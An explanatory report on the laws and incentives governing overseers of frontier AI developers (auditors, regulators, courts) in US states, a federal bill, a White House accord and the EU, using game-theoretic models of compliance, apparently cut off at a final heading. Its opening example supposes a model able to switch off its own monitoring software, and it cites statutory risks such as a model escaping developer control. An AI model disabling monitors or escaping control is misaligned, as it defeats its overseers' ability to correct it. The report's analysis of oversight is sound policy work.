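# What Holds Regulators, Auditors and Courts to the Rules on Frontier AI

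## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and what rules bind the overseers?

Frontier AI regulation is the set of laws and public commitments that apply to frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general AI models. Most of these rules require a developer to write a plan for managing the risk of a catastrophe, follow it, and report serious incidents. Employees of public agencies read the reports and bring cases, private auditors inspect the company from outside, and judges decide the disputes. These overseers have their own rules to follow, such as those on conflicts of interest, and they can break them just as developers can.

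Suppose a developer hires an outside evaluator to test a new model before release, and the evaluator finds that the model can switch off the software that monitors it. A blunt report protects the public, but the evaluator may lose the next contract because the developer can choose a different evaluator for its next model. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, recalls evaluators telling her about this worry: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

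Two sets of rules apply in this case. Rules on the developer determine whether a test is required, what records the evaluator may see, and what the company must publish afterwards. Rules on the overseer determine whether the evaluator may own shares in the company, take a job there, or leave the finding out. The developer could obey every rule that applies to it, and the public would still get a misleading document if the evaluator had softened the report.

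Judges and regulators' employees are public officials, but private auditors are not. A regulator's employee, such as a lawyer in a state attorney general's office, draws a public salary and can use state power to seek penalties. A private auditor sells a service, usually to the company it inspects, and has only the access that a contract or statute provides. A judge decides cases that others bring.

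An incentive is anything that makes one choice more attractive than another to the person choosing. The evaluator in the example has an incentive to soften the report in order to win the next contract, and may have others to be blunt, such as a reputation for finding problems. Accountability means that somebody else can find out what the overseer did, demand an explanation and impose a consequence. A personal accountability cost is a consequence that falls on the individual, such as lost pay, a lost licence, a damaged reputation, a fine or prison. A heavy penalty on an auditing firm can have little effect on the employee who wrote the report.

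A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium when nobody gains by being the only one to change. The AI policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, gives the example of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top grade, the bank took its business to a more compliant competitor. Because its rivals would be lenient, each agency did best by being lenient too. Candid auditing can also be an equilibrium, but only if a firm that turns lenient suffers for it, for instance because customers, officials or other auditors notice its soft report and act on it. Otherwise the first lenient firm takes the business. An equilibrium is called a coordination equilibrium when each person does best by doing what the others are expected to do.

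Capture, the last of the four, occurs when an overseer's decisions come to serve the companies it oversees rather than the public purpose of the rules. This can happen without bribery, because an official who depends on a company for technical knowledge, and who may want to work there one day, can drift toward its views without noticing. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a September paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warns about capture and about rules that protect established firms from competitors.

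### Illinois, California and New York

Three US states have passed laws specifically for frontier developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they share one template, with nearly the same definitions and thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws focus mainly on catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

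Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) distinguishes disclosure, where the developer describes its own conduct, from independent verification, where an outsider examines it. California's and New York's laws on developers rely on disclosure, and Illinois has added verification. A law that relies on disclosure alone involves no auditors, so it needs no rules to bind them.

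Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the date as 6 July, which fits press reports of a Monday signing, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and pay fees toward the cost of administering the law. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, their written plan for managing catastrophic risk, and hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. No earlier US law required such an audit.

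The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may pay for the audit but may not make the payment depend on the result. The audit report must describe material deviations from the law, assess the developer's internal controls, disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial accounting that phrase refers to published rulebooks, but its meaning for frontier AI is much less settled. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators, according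 to Jefferson Public Radio.

The Act itself apparently sets no penalty for an auditor who breaks these rules. Its section on penalties names only large frontier developers, who can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state could perhaps act against a conflicted auditor indirectly by fining the developer who hired one, arguing that the developer never obtained the "independent audit" that the law requires. That argument does not help much with an auditor who has no conflict on paper but leaves out a bad finding. The Act keeps other legal duties in place, so a claim for fraud or breach of contract might still be possible.

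Someone would also have to notice that an auditor had done the job badly. The developer publishes the audit report with redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons, and sends the redacted version to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. It may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises. These precautions are meant to prevent harmful leaks of model weights or weapons information, but they also leave officials with less material for judging the auditor's work.

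The Illinois General Assembly also gave officials duties. The emergency management agency and the attorney general must review the incident reports that developers send them and limit access to confidential risk assessments to staff who need them. From 2029 the agency must also report to the legislature every year. The Act sets no sanction for officials who fail in these duties. Under the Act, only the attorney general can sue a developer for penalties and private citizens have no right to sue, so nobody else can bring a good case that the attorney general declines. Illinois has a general ethics statute for state officials and inspectors general to investigate them, but the question of who holds overseers to the rules applies to those inspectors too.

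California's first frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. SB 53 does not require an audit. As Latham & Watkins point out, a developer only has to describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks, which is a statement of company policy.

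On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, both concerning auditors. The first is SB 813. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and has no operational or management dependence on the companies it assesses. An IVO may accept payment from those companies at reasonable market rates, provided the payment does not depend on the findings. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Grounds for it to consider include conflicts of interest, misrepresentation in an audit report, inadequate documentation and lapses in cybersecurity.

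SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO. Their incentive to hire one is that, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge or jury will therefore have to decide how much weight to give a private auditor's findings, and the auditor's independence will probably be one of the points in dispute.

The second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group: everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct such an audit from 1 January 2029 without joining a public registry. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, and may not take on an audit if they have a financial or other relationship likely to impair their objectivity. Mondaq adds that auditors may not evaluate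 their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Anyone can report misconduct through the registry, and the agency can then investigate, remove the auditor and refer the matter to the attorney general. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy, which already disciplines that profession, investigates instead.

The statutes gave the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the IVO criteria and until 1 January 2029 to open the registry. Newsom shortened both periods nine days after signing them. The California Governor's Office's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets 1 May 2027 for the criteria and 1 December 2027 for the registry. (Mondaq gives both months for the registry, but the order supports December.) The order also called for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including a requirement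 that large developers accept IVOs on site as embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access much like an employee's.

The order binds officials, but fairly weakly. Under its closing paragraph, it creates no right enforceable in court. If the agency misses the December date, the governor can complain and perhaps replace people, but a court can't enforce anything until the statute's own deadline passes more than a year later. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, before either of the new dates, so their force depends on whether the next governor chooses to keep them.

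Illinois requires developers to be audited but has little power over the auditors. California regulates auditors through a registry but does not require audits. The registry covers audits of compliance with "state law", and registrants must list the California laws under which they work, so an auditor who examines a developer only for Illinois's purposes may well fall outside it. The California agency could clarify this through its power to issue regulations. Even if the registry does cover these auditors, the first Illinois audits can begin a full year before California's ban on unregistered auditors.

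New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same kind of framework and transparency reports, a disclosure statement that developers renew every two years, and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties similar in size to Illinois's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services supervises developers. The Act requires no outside audit, so its overseers are all officials. Sources disagree about the Act's reach: Levi and colleagues report a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries and a minimum of $100 million in computing costs, while Latham & Watkins treat the definitions as materially the same as California's, which fits the amended text. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

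### The federal bill and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill before Congress from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would set rules for both AI developers and the IVOs that assess them. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee IVOs. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain an IVO for continuous assessment and give it access to unredacted records at any time. An IVO that determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so the evaluator in the opening example would lose some discretion over a grave finding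 if it were working as an IVO.

The bill forbids material misrepresentations in an IVO's reports. In the bill's summary, the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day applies to developers' violations, so sanctions on a dishonest IVO would presumably come through the licensing rules, which the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, would report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the AI industry.

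The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing at which the Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, and could then go to the federal district court and the appeals court in Washington, D.C. Every order would also go to Congress. These safeguards mostly protect against an official who acts too readily. The summary describes no comparable procedure for a Secretary who does nothing after an IVO's warning, apart from semiannual reports to Congress on how the Secretary has used the power.

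Passing the bill would also undo much of the states' work. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. It does not name SB 813 or AB 1405, whose duties fall mainly on auditors, and those might survive. The bill is not close to becoming law. Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote in September, and on 26 November Broadband Breakfast still described the FRONTIER Act as a proposal, with OpenAI among its supporters. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

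The executive branch has taken a voluntary route in the meantime. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord. According to National Law Review, it has four layers. A company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

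The Accord had no dates until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the six companies have since accepted (SpaceX now stands in for xAI, which it owns). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first compliance meeting. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

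The Accord contains almost no rules for auditors. National Law Review notes that it sets no qualifications or standard of independence for them and does not require them to publish their findings. It designates no agency to supervise compliance and carries no penalties. The only body it places above the auditor is a committee of the audited company's own board. An evaluator who softened a report under the Accord would not violate any of its rules, though they might breach a contract.

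### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives officials most of the work of overseeing frontier models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, developers' duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

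National authorities mostly police AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models, within their own countries. Notified bodies are testing organisations that a national authority approves to certify certain high-risk products before sale. They must be independent of the companies whose products they assess, and the authority can suspend or withdraw their status. They resemble California's IVOs in this respect, but they do not certify frontier models themselves. The main overseers of frontier developers in Europe are Commission employees, who are subject to the EU's staff rules. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

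### The regimes side by side

As of early December 2026, little of this oversight system is operating. SB 53 and the EU's rules on general-purpose models are in force, but no US law yet requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit, and California has until May to set the requirements for IVOs. In the table, "empty" means the regime has no rule of its own on that point.

| Regime and status | Overseer | Main rule on the overseer | Who can act if the overseer breaks it |
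|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (signed; audits from 1 January 2028) | Private auditor whom the developer chooses | No financial interest in the developer; no pay that depends on the result | Empty for the auditor; the attorney general can seek penalties from the developer |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Attorney general; Office of Emergency Services | General law on public office; no auditor | Courts and legislature, under general law |
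| California SB 813 (signed; criteria due 1 May 2027) | Designated IVO | Independence from the company it assesses | Government Operations Agency, by suspending or ending the designation |
| California AB 1405 (signed; registry due 1 December 2027) | Registered auditor | No interest or relationship likely to impair objectivity | Government Operations Agency; attorney general; Board of Accountancy for accountants |
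| New York RAISE Act (takes effect 1 January 2027) | Attorney general; Department of Financial Services | General law on public office; no auditor | Courts and legislature, under general law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed IVO | No material misrepresentation in reports | Under Secretary of Commerce, through licensing |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding and time limits for emergency orders | Federal courts in Washington, D.C. |
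| White House Accord (voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026) | External auditor whom the company chooses | Empty: no qualifications or standard of independence | Empty: no agency and no penalty |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforcement from 2 August 2026) | AI Office | The Act's limits on its powers; EU staff rules | Court of Justice for fines; the Commission for staff discipline |
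| EU AI Act, high-risk products | Notified body | Independence from the company it assesses | National authority that approved it |

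## If every overseer needs an overseer, why do any comply?

If a legislature filled the empty cells in the table above by appointing somebody to watch the auditors, that watcher might be lazy, frightened or open to bribes, and would need watching too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes this problem from the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to post guards over a wife because nobody can trust the guards either. The first guards need a second group to guard them, the second group needs a third, and so on in an infinite regress, but no society has an unlimited supply of guards. Having each guard watch several others only postpones the problem, because a guard's attention is limited.

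Officials enforce many rules, if imperfectly, and Hurwicz's lecture gives several reasons why the series of overseers can stop.

### Where the series of guards can stop

Some enforcement needs no guard. Hurwicz mentions parking lots with devices that slash the tyres of any car leaving by the wrong exit. The nearest equivalent for an AI evaluator might be an unalterable log of its tests. The log would show which tests the evaluator ran, but not whether the report described the results fairly.

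The series can also stop at a person who doesn't need watching. Hurwicz coined the word "intervenors" for people whose own ethics rule out corruption and who have the power, money or standing to discourage it in others. He thought such people existed but were rare, and believed that well-functioning societies try to choose their judges and rulers from among them. In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard, in effect assuming that every guardian is an intervenor.

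Voters can also end the chain of overseers. If a corrupt agency's supervisors are elected, the citizens harmed by the corruption can vote them out, and those citizens need no overseer. Illinois, California and New York elect their attorneys general, so this applies in principle to the state laws on frontier AI. The check is probably weak in practice, because a voter would have to learn from a redacted document that the attorney general had let a lax audit pass, and then care about that more than about the rest of the attorney general's record.

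Ambition, like ethics, can lead officials to enforce the rules. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Unelected higher judicial officials then set up a sting that led to arrests and prosecutions. The sting advanced their careers and protected them from blame for the corruption, so Hurwicz saw no need to assume they were unusually virtuous. He names neither the agency nor the year, and the story is more an illustration than evidence.

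Three guards can keep one another in line if they watch each other in a closed loop. Guard 1 watches a treasure and does not steal it because guard 2 would report the theft. Guard 2 would report it because guard 3 would otherwise report guard 2 for keeping quiet. Guard 3 would do that because guard 1 would otherwise report guard 3 for keeping quiet about guard 2. No fourth guard is necessary because guard 1 watches guard 3. California's planned registry of AI auditors could support a loose version of this, since rival auditors could report one another through it.

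Hurwicz's important condition is that watching must succeed in producing honest behaviour. Suppose guard 1 expects guard 2 to keep quiet in return for a share, guard 2 expects the same of guard 3, and guard 3 expects the same of guard 1. All three can then empty the treasury together, even though every guard still has a watcher. The loop solves the shortage of guards, but it works only if the guards expect one another to act.

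Hurwicz recognised this difficulty in a more general form. He objected when economists said that an equilibrium enforces itself by definition, because they usually compared only the moves that the rules allow, whereas people can also cheat. Ideally, enforcement would make obeying the better choice whatever anyone else did. But a normally law-abiding person may gain nothing by obeying the rules when everyone else is breaking them, so Hurwicz settled for a weaker standard of successful enforcement.

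### Why a law changes no payoffs by itself

In the traditional economic account, a law works by penalizing an act. A driver slows down because the expected fine outweighs the time saved by speeding. This account assumes that the police officer will write the ticket and the judge will uphold it. In ThePrint's *Why so many Indian laws look good on paper but languish in real life*, the economist Kaushik Basu objects that it treats officials as robots when they have aims of their own.

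Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, independently raised the same objection in its most extreme form. They imagine a "Game of Life" that includes every person and every action physically open to them. Anyone can try to lock up anyone else, and whether the attempt succeeds depends on how many people help. Passing a law neither adds actions to this game nor removes any. It is what game theorists call "cheap talk", a message that is free to send and does not itself alter what anyone can do or gain. Suppose a law requires everyone to pay 12.27% of their income in tax. However taxpayers, tax collectors, judges and jailers would behave under that law, they could behave in exactly the same way without it, and none of them would gain by being the only one to stop.

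People and governments have sometimes acted differently from what written law required. During the Second World War, the US government imprisoned Japanese Americans and took their property without due process. The Constitution forbade this, but the courts, up to the Supreme Court, allowed it. Connecticut had a law against contraceptives that almost everyone ignored, including the police. After the United States took California from Mexico, people there kept applying Mexican law for a long time, although it no longer had any legal force.

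Basu's lecture *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) illustrates the argument with a numerical example. Two citizens can each cooperate or cheat. They get 7 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 8 and leaves the other with 1. Cheating is better whatever the other citizen does. A fine of 2 for cheating reverses this, because a lone cheat now gets 6, less than the 7 from cooperating, and two cheats get nothing. Basu then adds a third player whom the textbook account leaves out, the enforcer, who gets 1 for enforcing in every case. Looking away gives the enforcer nothing if both citizens cooperate and 2 if either cheats. The game then has two equilibria. In one, both citizens cooperate and the enforcer stands ready to collect fines. In the other, both cheat and the enforcer looks away. Both equilibria existed before anyone wrote the law, so the law can matter only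 by leading people to expect one rather than the other.

The legal scholar Ana Odorović (2020), reviewing Basu's book on the theory, found two faults in this game. First, the enforcer earns less by punishing cheats than by ignoring them, so it is unclear why any enforcer would punish them. Second, if enforcers punish because they fear a superior, the law must have changed the payoffs after all, since no superior would punish an officer for ignoring a speed limit that did not exist.

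The first criticism is sound. An enforcer who had already seen a citizen cheat would do better to look away, so Basu's lawful equilibrium holds only if the enforcer commits to a choice beforehand. Basu later adds a magistrate above the police officer, but someone must give the magistrate a reason to act, and the regress starts again unless the enforcers check one another. The second criticism seems to me largely a disagreement about words. A superior could punish the officer without any law, but normally does so only once a law exists, because the law changes what superiors, officers and drivers expect of one another.

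Dasgupta and Radoniqi (2021), in *Republic of Beliefs*, tested the theory in a laboratory with 288 students in Kosovo, where surveys found widespread distrust of the courts. One student played an official who owed a citizen a service and could demand a bribe. The citizen could refuse, pay quietly, or pay and report. When a random draw decided whether the official was caught, demands for bribes fell if the rules gave citizens immunity and a refund for reporting. The experimenters then kept those rules but added a judge, to whom the official could offer a share of the bribe. The judge kept the money whether or not they helped the official, so they gained nothing by helping. Even so, demands for bribes rose again (p = 0.02) to about the level without immunity, and citizens reported less often.

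The students apparently expected judges to behave as they believed judges in Kosovo did. In a separate survey, other participants rated a judge's favours as strongly unacceptable, so disapproval of corruption evidently did not stop people from planning around it. The experiment is a limited test because Dasgupta and Radoniqi did not measure beliefs directly, and because adding the judge gave the official a new option as well as a new reason for doubt.

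### A game between two overseers

The smallest loop has two overseers who check each other, such as evaluators at rival firms who read each other's reports on frontier models. Each can follow the rules or shade, which means softening a finding, skipping a test or overlooking a conflict of interest. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative size matters.

An overseer who follows the rules loses 1 if the other does too, because of the extra work and the irritated client. The loss is 5 if the other shades, because clients then move to the more lenient firm. An overseer who shades gains 3, but if the other follows the rules, the other reports the breach and the one who shaded loses F. This penalty covers everything that person loses by being held personally accountable. An overseer who shades doesn't report anyone.

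| An overseer's payoff | The other follows | The other shades |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | −1 | −5 |
| Shade | 3 − F | 3 |

Neither overseer knows in advance what the other will do. Let p be the chance, in one overseer's estimation, that the other follows. Following then yields −1 with probability p and −5 otherwise, an average of −5 + 4p. Shading yields 3 − pF on average. Following is at least as good when

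−5 + 4p ≥ 3 − pF, which rearranges to p ≥ 8/(4 + F).

With a penalty of 10, an overseer should follow the rules if the chance that the other does so is at least 8/14, or 0.57. Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers that threshold to 8/24, or 0.33, so a heavier penalty makes overseers willing to follow the rules when they are less sure that the other will. With a penalty below 4, the threshold would exceed 1, so shading is better even if the other is certain to follow the rules.

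When the penalty F is above 4, two overseers who both follow are in equilibrium, because either would lose by being the only one to shade. Two overseers who both shade are also in equilibrium, however large F is. If one overseer is certain to shade, p is zero for the other, who gets −5 from following and 3 from shading. F doesn't affect this comparison because the only person who could trigger the penalty is also shading.

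The overseers even prefer this outcome, since each gets 3 when both shade and loses 1 when both follow. The enforcer in Basu's game also prefers the lawless equilibrium, where he gets 2, to the lawful one, where he gets 1. Soft reports harm the public, which isn't one of the players.

### When the order comes from above

When overseers are public officials, a political superior may also tell them to break the law. Dragu and Polborn's *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* starts from the fact that a ruler needs soldiers, police officers and other administrators to carry out policies, and that they can choose how much effort to put in.

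In the model, the ruler picks a policy that is either within a legal limit or beyond it, and each administrator then decides how hard to work on it. Administrators risk punishment only for work on an unlawful policy. If the ruler later loses power, they may be prosecuted or dismissed, and those who did more face heavier punishment. The ruler is more likely to stay in power if the administrators work hard, so each one's risk depends on what the others do. If they all work hard, the regime survives and punishment is unlikely, but if most hold back, the regime may fall and the few who worked hard risk punishment.

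In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, administrators put effort of 2 into a lawful policy. An unlawful policy has two stable outcomes, one with effort of 1.876, which is nearly full cooperation, and one with effort of 0.592. The potential punishments are the same in both, but by the example's formulas, the chance of being held accountable for the crime is about 3% when everyone works hard and about 84% when everyone holds back.

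The ruler compares a lawful policy that administrators carry out fully with a preferred unlawful one that they carry out less well. If administrators would work hard on either policy, the ruler obeys the law only when the legal limit is within 0.124 of the policy the ruler would most like. If they would hold back on the unlawful one, the ruler obeys at distances of up to 1.408. Dragu and Polborn attribute the first 0.124 to sanctions and the remaining 1.284 to the administrators' expectations of one another. Expectations therefore account for about nine-tenths of the restraint in this example, though different numbers would give a different share. Penalties alone are a poor measure of how well a country restrains its ruler, because a country with mild penalties and officials who expect one another to hold back can restrain its ruler better than one with harsh penalties and officials who don't.

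A ruler who understands this will try to get around it. Dragu and Polborn list keeping the policy secret, appointing relatives and others who would fall with the regime anyway, and writing vague emergency clauses into the constitution to give abuses legal cover. The restraint also depends on the ruler needing people to do the work, which AI could change.

Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, consider officials who fear punishment for refusing an unlawful order. Under the rule of law, a government that respects the constitution will not enforce its predecessor's unlawful acts, so an official who refuses risks punishment only if the government persists in its violation. In their model, an official refuses when their distaste for the order is at least as large as the punishment multiplied by its probability. If the punishment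 is 1 and the distaste 0.3, the official refuses if they think a return to legality is at least 70% likely.

Refusals reinforce one another here too, because each one makes the unlawful policy less rewarding and harder to enforce. The government is then more likely to give up, so the next official has less to fear from refusing. If everyone knows exactly how much the government stands to gain from its violation, it backs down when the gain is small and persists when the gain is large. For gains in between, either outcome is possible, depending on what officials believe.

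Naqvi and colleagues then suppose that each official sees the government's gain with a slight error, which removes the ambiguity. Officials who see a very small gain refuse whatever the others do, because the government would back down anyway. Those who see a slightly larger gain realise that some colleagues will refuse, so they refuse too. Officials who see a very large gain comply, and the same reasoning leads those who see a slightly smaller gain to comply as well. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single threshold, below which the government returns to legality. The government anticipates this, so if it is unsure enough of what the violation will eventually bring, it needs a bigger temptation to break the law in the first place.

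A federal employee whose superior unlawfully orders them to drop a case against a favoured AI company is in a milder version of this position, but the models only partly apply. Dragu and Polborn had torture and the shooting of demonstrators in mind, and Naqvi and colleagues assume that everyone can clearly see when the government has broken the law. An order to drop a case can look like ordinary discretion, and few successors would prosecute the employee who obeyed it.

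### Bad equilibria, and how a group might leave one

The account allows bad equilibria as readily as good ones. Basu gives the example of caste in India. A person who does not believe in caste may still follow its rules for fear of ostracism, and the neighbours who would ostracise them may be acting from the same fear. The credit rating agencies before 2008 were in a similar position. Mutual expectation sustained those arrangements just as it keeps honest auditors honest, so the fact that overseers check one another is not enough to reassure a regulator.

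This also makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain any law's success or failure by whether people expected the law to work. It does make some testable predictions. One is that officials will ignore a law if at least one group needed to enforce it would do better by not cooperating. Another is that adding an official with discretion can undo a reform even if that official gains nothing from undoing it. The results from Kosovo fit the second prediction.

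The theory also doesn't explain very well how a group gets from one equilibrium to another. In the game between two overseers, raising F from 10 to 20 lowers the confidence an overseer needs, but it doesn't make either overseer more confident. If each is certain that the other will shade, some event has to change their minds, such as Hurwicz's sting operation, which came from people outside the corrupt arrangement who stood to gain by ending it. *Guarding the guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2017) suggests a slower route, in which people in power share it more widely than they would like, so that more people benefit from the existing order and defend it.

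Mailath and colleagues include a small model of how a group comes to follow one person. Three people must repeatedly agree on one of two actions, and each receives a hint about which is better. They begin by following the majority. If the majority is wrong and one dissenter is right, they follow the dissenter until that person is wrong and the other two are right. Over time, better-informed people lead more often. But even if all three are equally good, with hints that are right 80% of the time, they follow a single person about 43% of the time according to the formula, although the majority would be right more often. An AI evaluator who caught a danger that others had missed might gain influence in the same way, and might keep it for longer than their judgement deserved.

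### Overseers who comply from conviction

All these models leave out conscience, as most of their inventors admit. Mailath and colleagues set guilt aside for simplicity but accept that a law can make people feel guilty. According to Odorović, Basu allows late in his book that a new law may give people pangs of conscience and so change the game after all. In the Kosovo experiment, about 20% of the citizens refused to pay a bribe, although refusing left them with 40 units of currency and paying quietly would almost always have left them with at least 250.

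Adding conviction to the game between two overseers changes the result more than raising the penalty does. Suppose an overseer checks and is checked by a colleague drawn at random from a larger group, and everyone knows that a certain share of the group follows the rules no matter what. The chance of meeting someone who follows the rules is then at least that share. With a penalty of 20, a committed share of one third is enough to make following the rules the best choice for everyone else, so universal shading is no longer an equilibrium. With a penalty of 10, the committed share has to be 57%. If it were only 20%, as among the citizens in Kosovo, the penalty would have to be 36.

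These people also provide the starting point that Naqvi and colleagues' argument requires, someone who refuses whatever the others do. A penalty alone, however large, can't create such a person in the two-overseer game. Conviction and self-interest can therefore work together to explain why overseers comply. A minority who would comply anyway can make compliance worthwhile for the rest, but only if the rest know the minority is there and expect it to report them.

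### A new group with little record

Judges and tax inspectors can form expectations from decades of watching their colleagues, but evaluators and regulators of frontier AI mostly have no such history to draw on. The first audits under Illinois's law will not start until 2028, and overseers in those audits will have few earlier cases to help them decide how to act.

Suppose an overseer treats every value of p, the probability that a colleague follows the rules, as equally plausible. After seeing n reports, of which m were candid, the sensible estimate of p is (m + 1)/(n + 2), which is one half before any reports arrive. If the penalty is 10, one half falls short of the 0.57 required, so the overseer shades. If all the others reason the same way, they shade too, and the early reports confirm everyone's low expectations. If the penalty is 20, one half is more than enough, so everyone starts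 by following the rules, and the early reports encourage them to continue. The dividing line is a penalty of 12. In an established profession with a long record of candour, the same difference in penalties might have no visible effect.

Early observations also have more influence. With a penalty of 20, a newcomer whose first observation is a soft report lowers their estimate to one third, exactly the threshold, and a second soft report leads them to start shading. An overseer who had already seen 70 candid reports out of 100 would lower their estimate only from 0.70 to 0.68 after two more soft ones.

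The calculation assumes that overseers can tell a soft report from a candid one, which is doubtful for frontier AI. A soft report on a dangerous model may look much like a candid report on a safe one, especially after the developer has redacted it. The group's small size could help, since people who know one another's work hear about lapses that nobody wrote down. But it also means that many of them depend on the same few customers and may be friends with the colleagues they would have to report.

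People who are willing to comply may not do so if they are unsure how many others in the group are willing, even when most are. Mailath and colleagues give the example of prudent drivers, who obey a speed limit if at least half of all drivers do, because speeders are easier to catch when they are few. Reckless drivers always speed. They make up either one third or two thirds of the population, and the larger figure is three times as likely. A driver who knows only that they themselves are prudent has some evidence that most drivers are prudent, but still expects only 47% of drivers to obey even if every prudent one does. That is just under half, so prudent drivers speed too, even when they are in fact two thirds of the population and could have kept to the limit together.

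A court that knows the true mix can help them by announcing a speed limit only when enough drivers will obey it. It will be tempted to announce limits at other times too, since even partial obedience saves lives. But if most drivers ignore one limit, nobody trusts the next. The court holds back only if it cares enough about the future, which in the example means valuing next year's benefits at two thirds or more of this year's. California's Government Operations Agency may face a similar choice when it writes its criteria for independent verification organizations. If it set strict criteria and then failed to apply them, auditors would learn to disregard the next set.

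Overseers must also believe that the rules will last. Naqvi and colleagues argue that confidence in a constitution grows with its age, and that formal law is not enough on its own. The Weimar Republic had a well-established rule of law, but many of its judges and civil servants probably regarded authoritarian government as the natural state of affairs. No frontier AI law is old, and if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, it would override Illinois's audit requirement, possibly before the first audit. An evaluator who expects the requirement to be overridden has less reason to build a good record under it by turning down clients who want leniency now.

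New overseers do arrive with expectations, however. The students in Kosovo brought theirs into a laboratory game with no real judges, and Californians kept applying Mexican law after it had lapsed. Accountants who register as AI auditors will come from a profession with its own disciplinary board, and a lawyer in an attorney general's office will have seen colleagues handle other kinds of cases. Evaluators from AI research have less such experience, and some have worked for the developers they will now inspect.

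## What do shared legal rules add?

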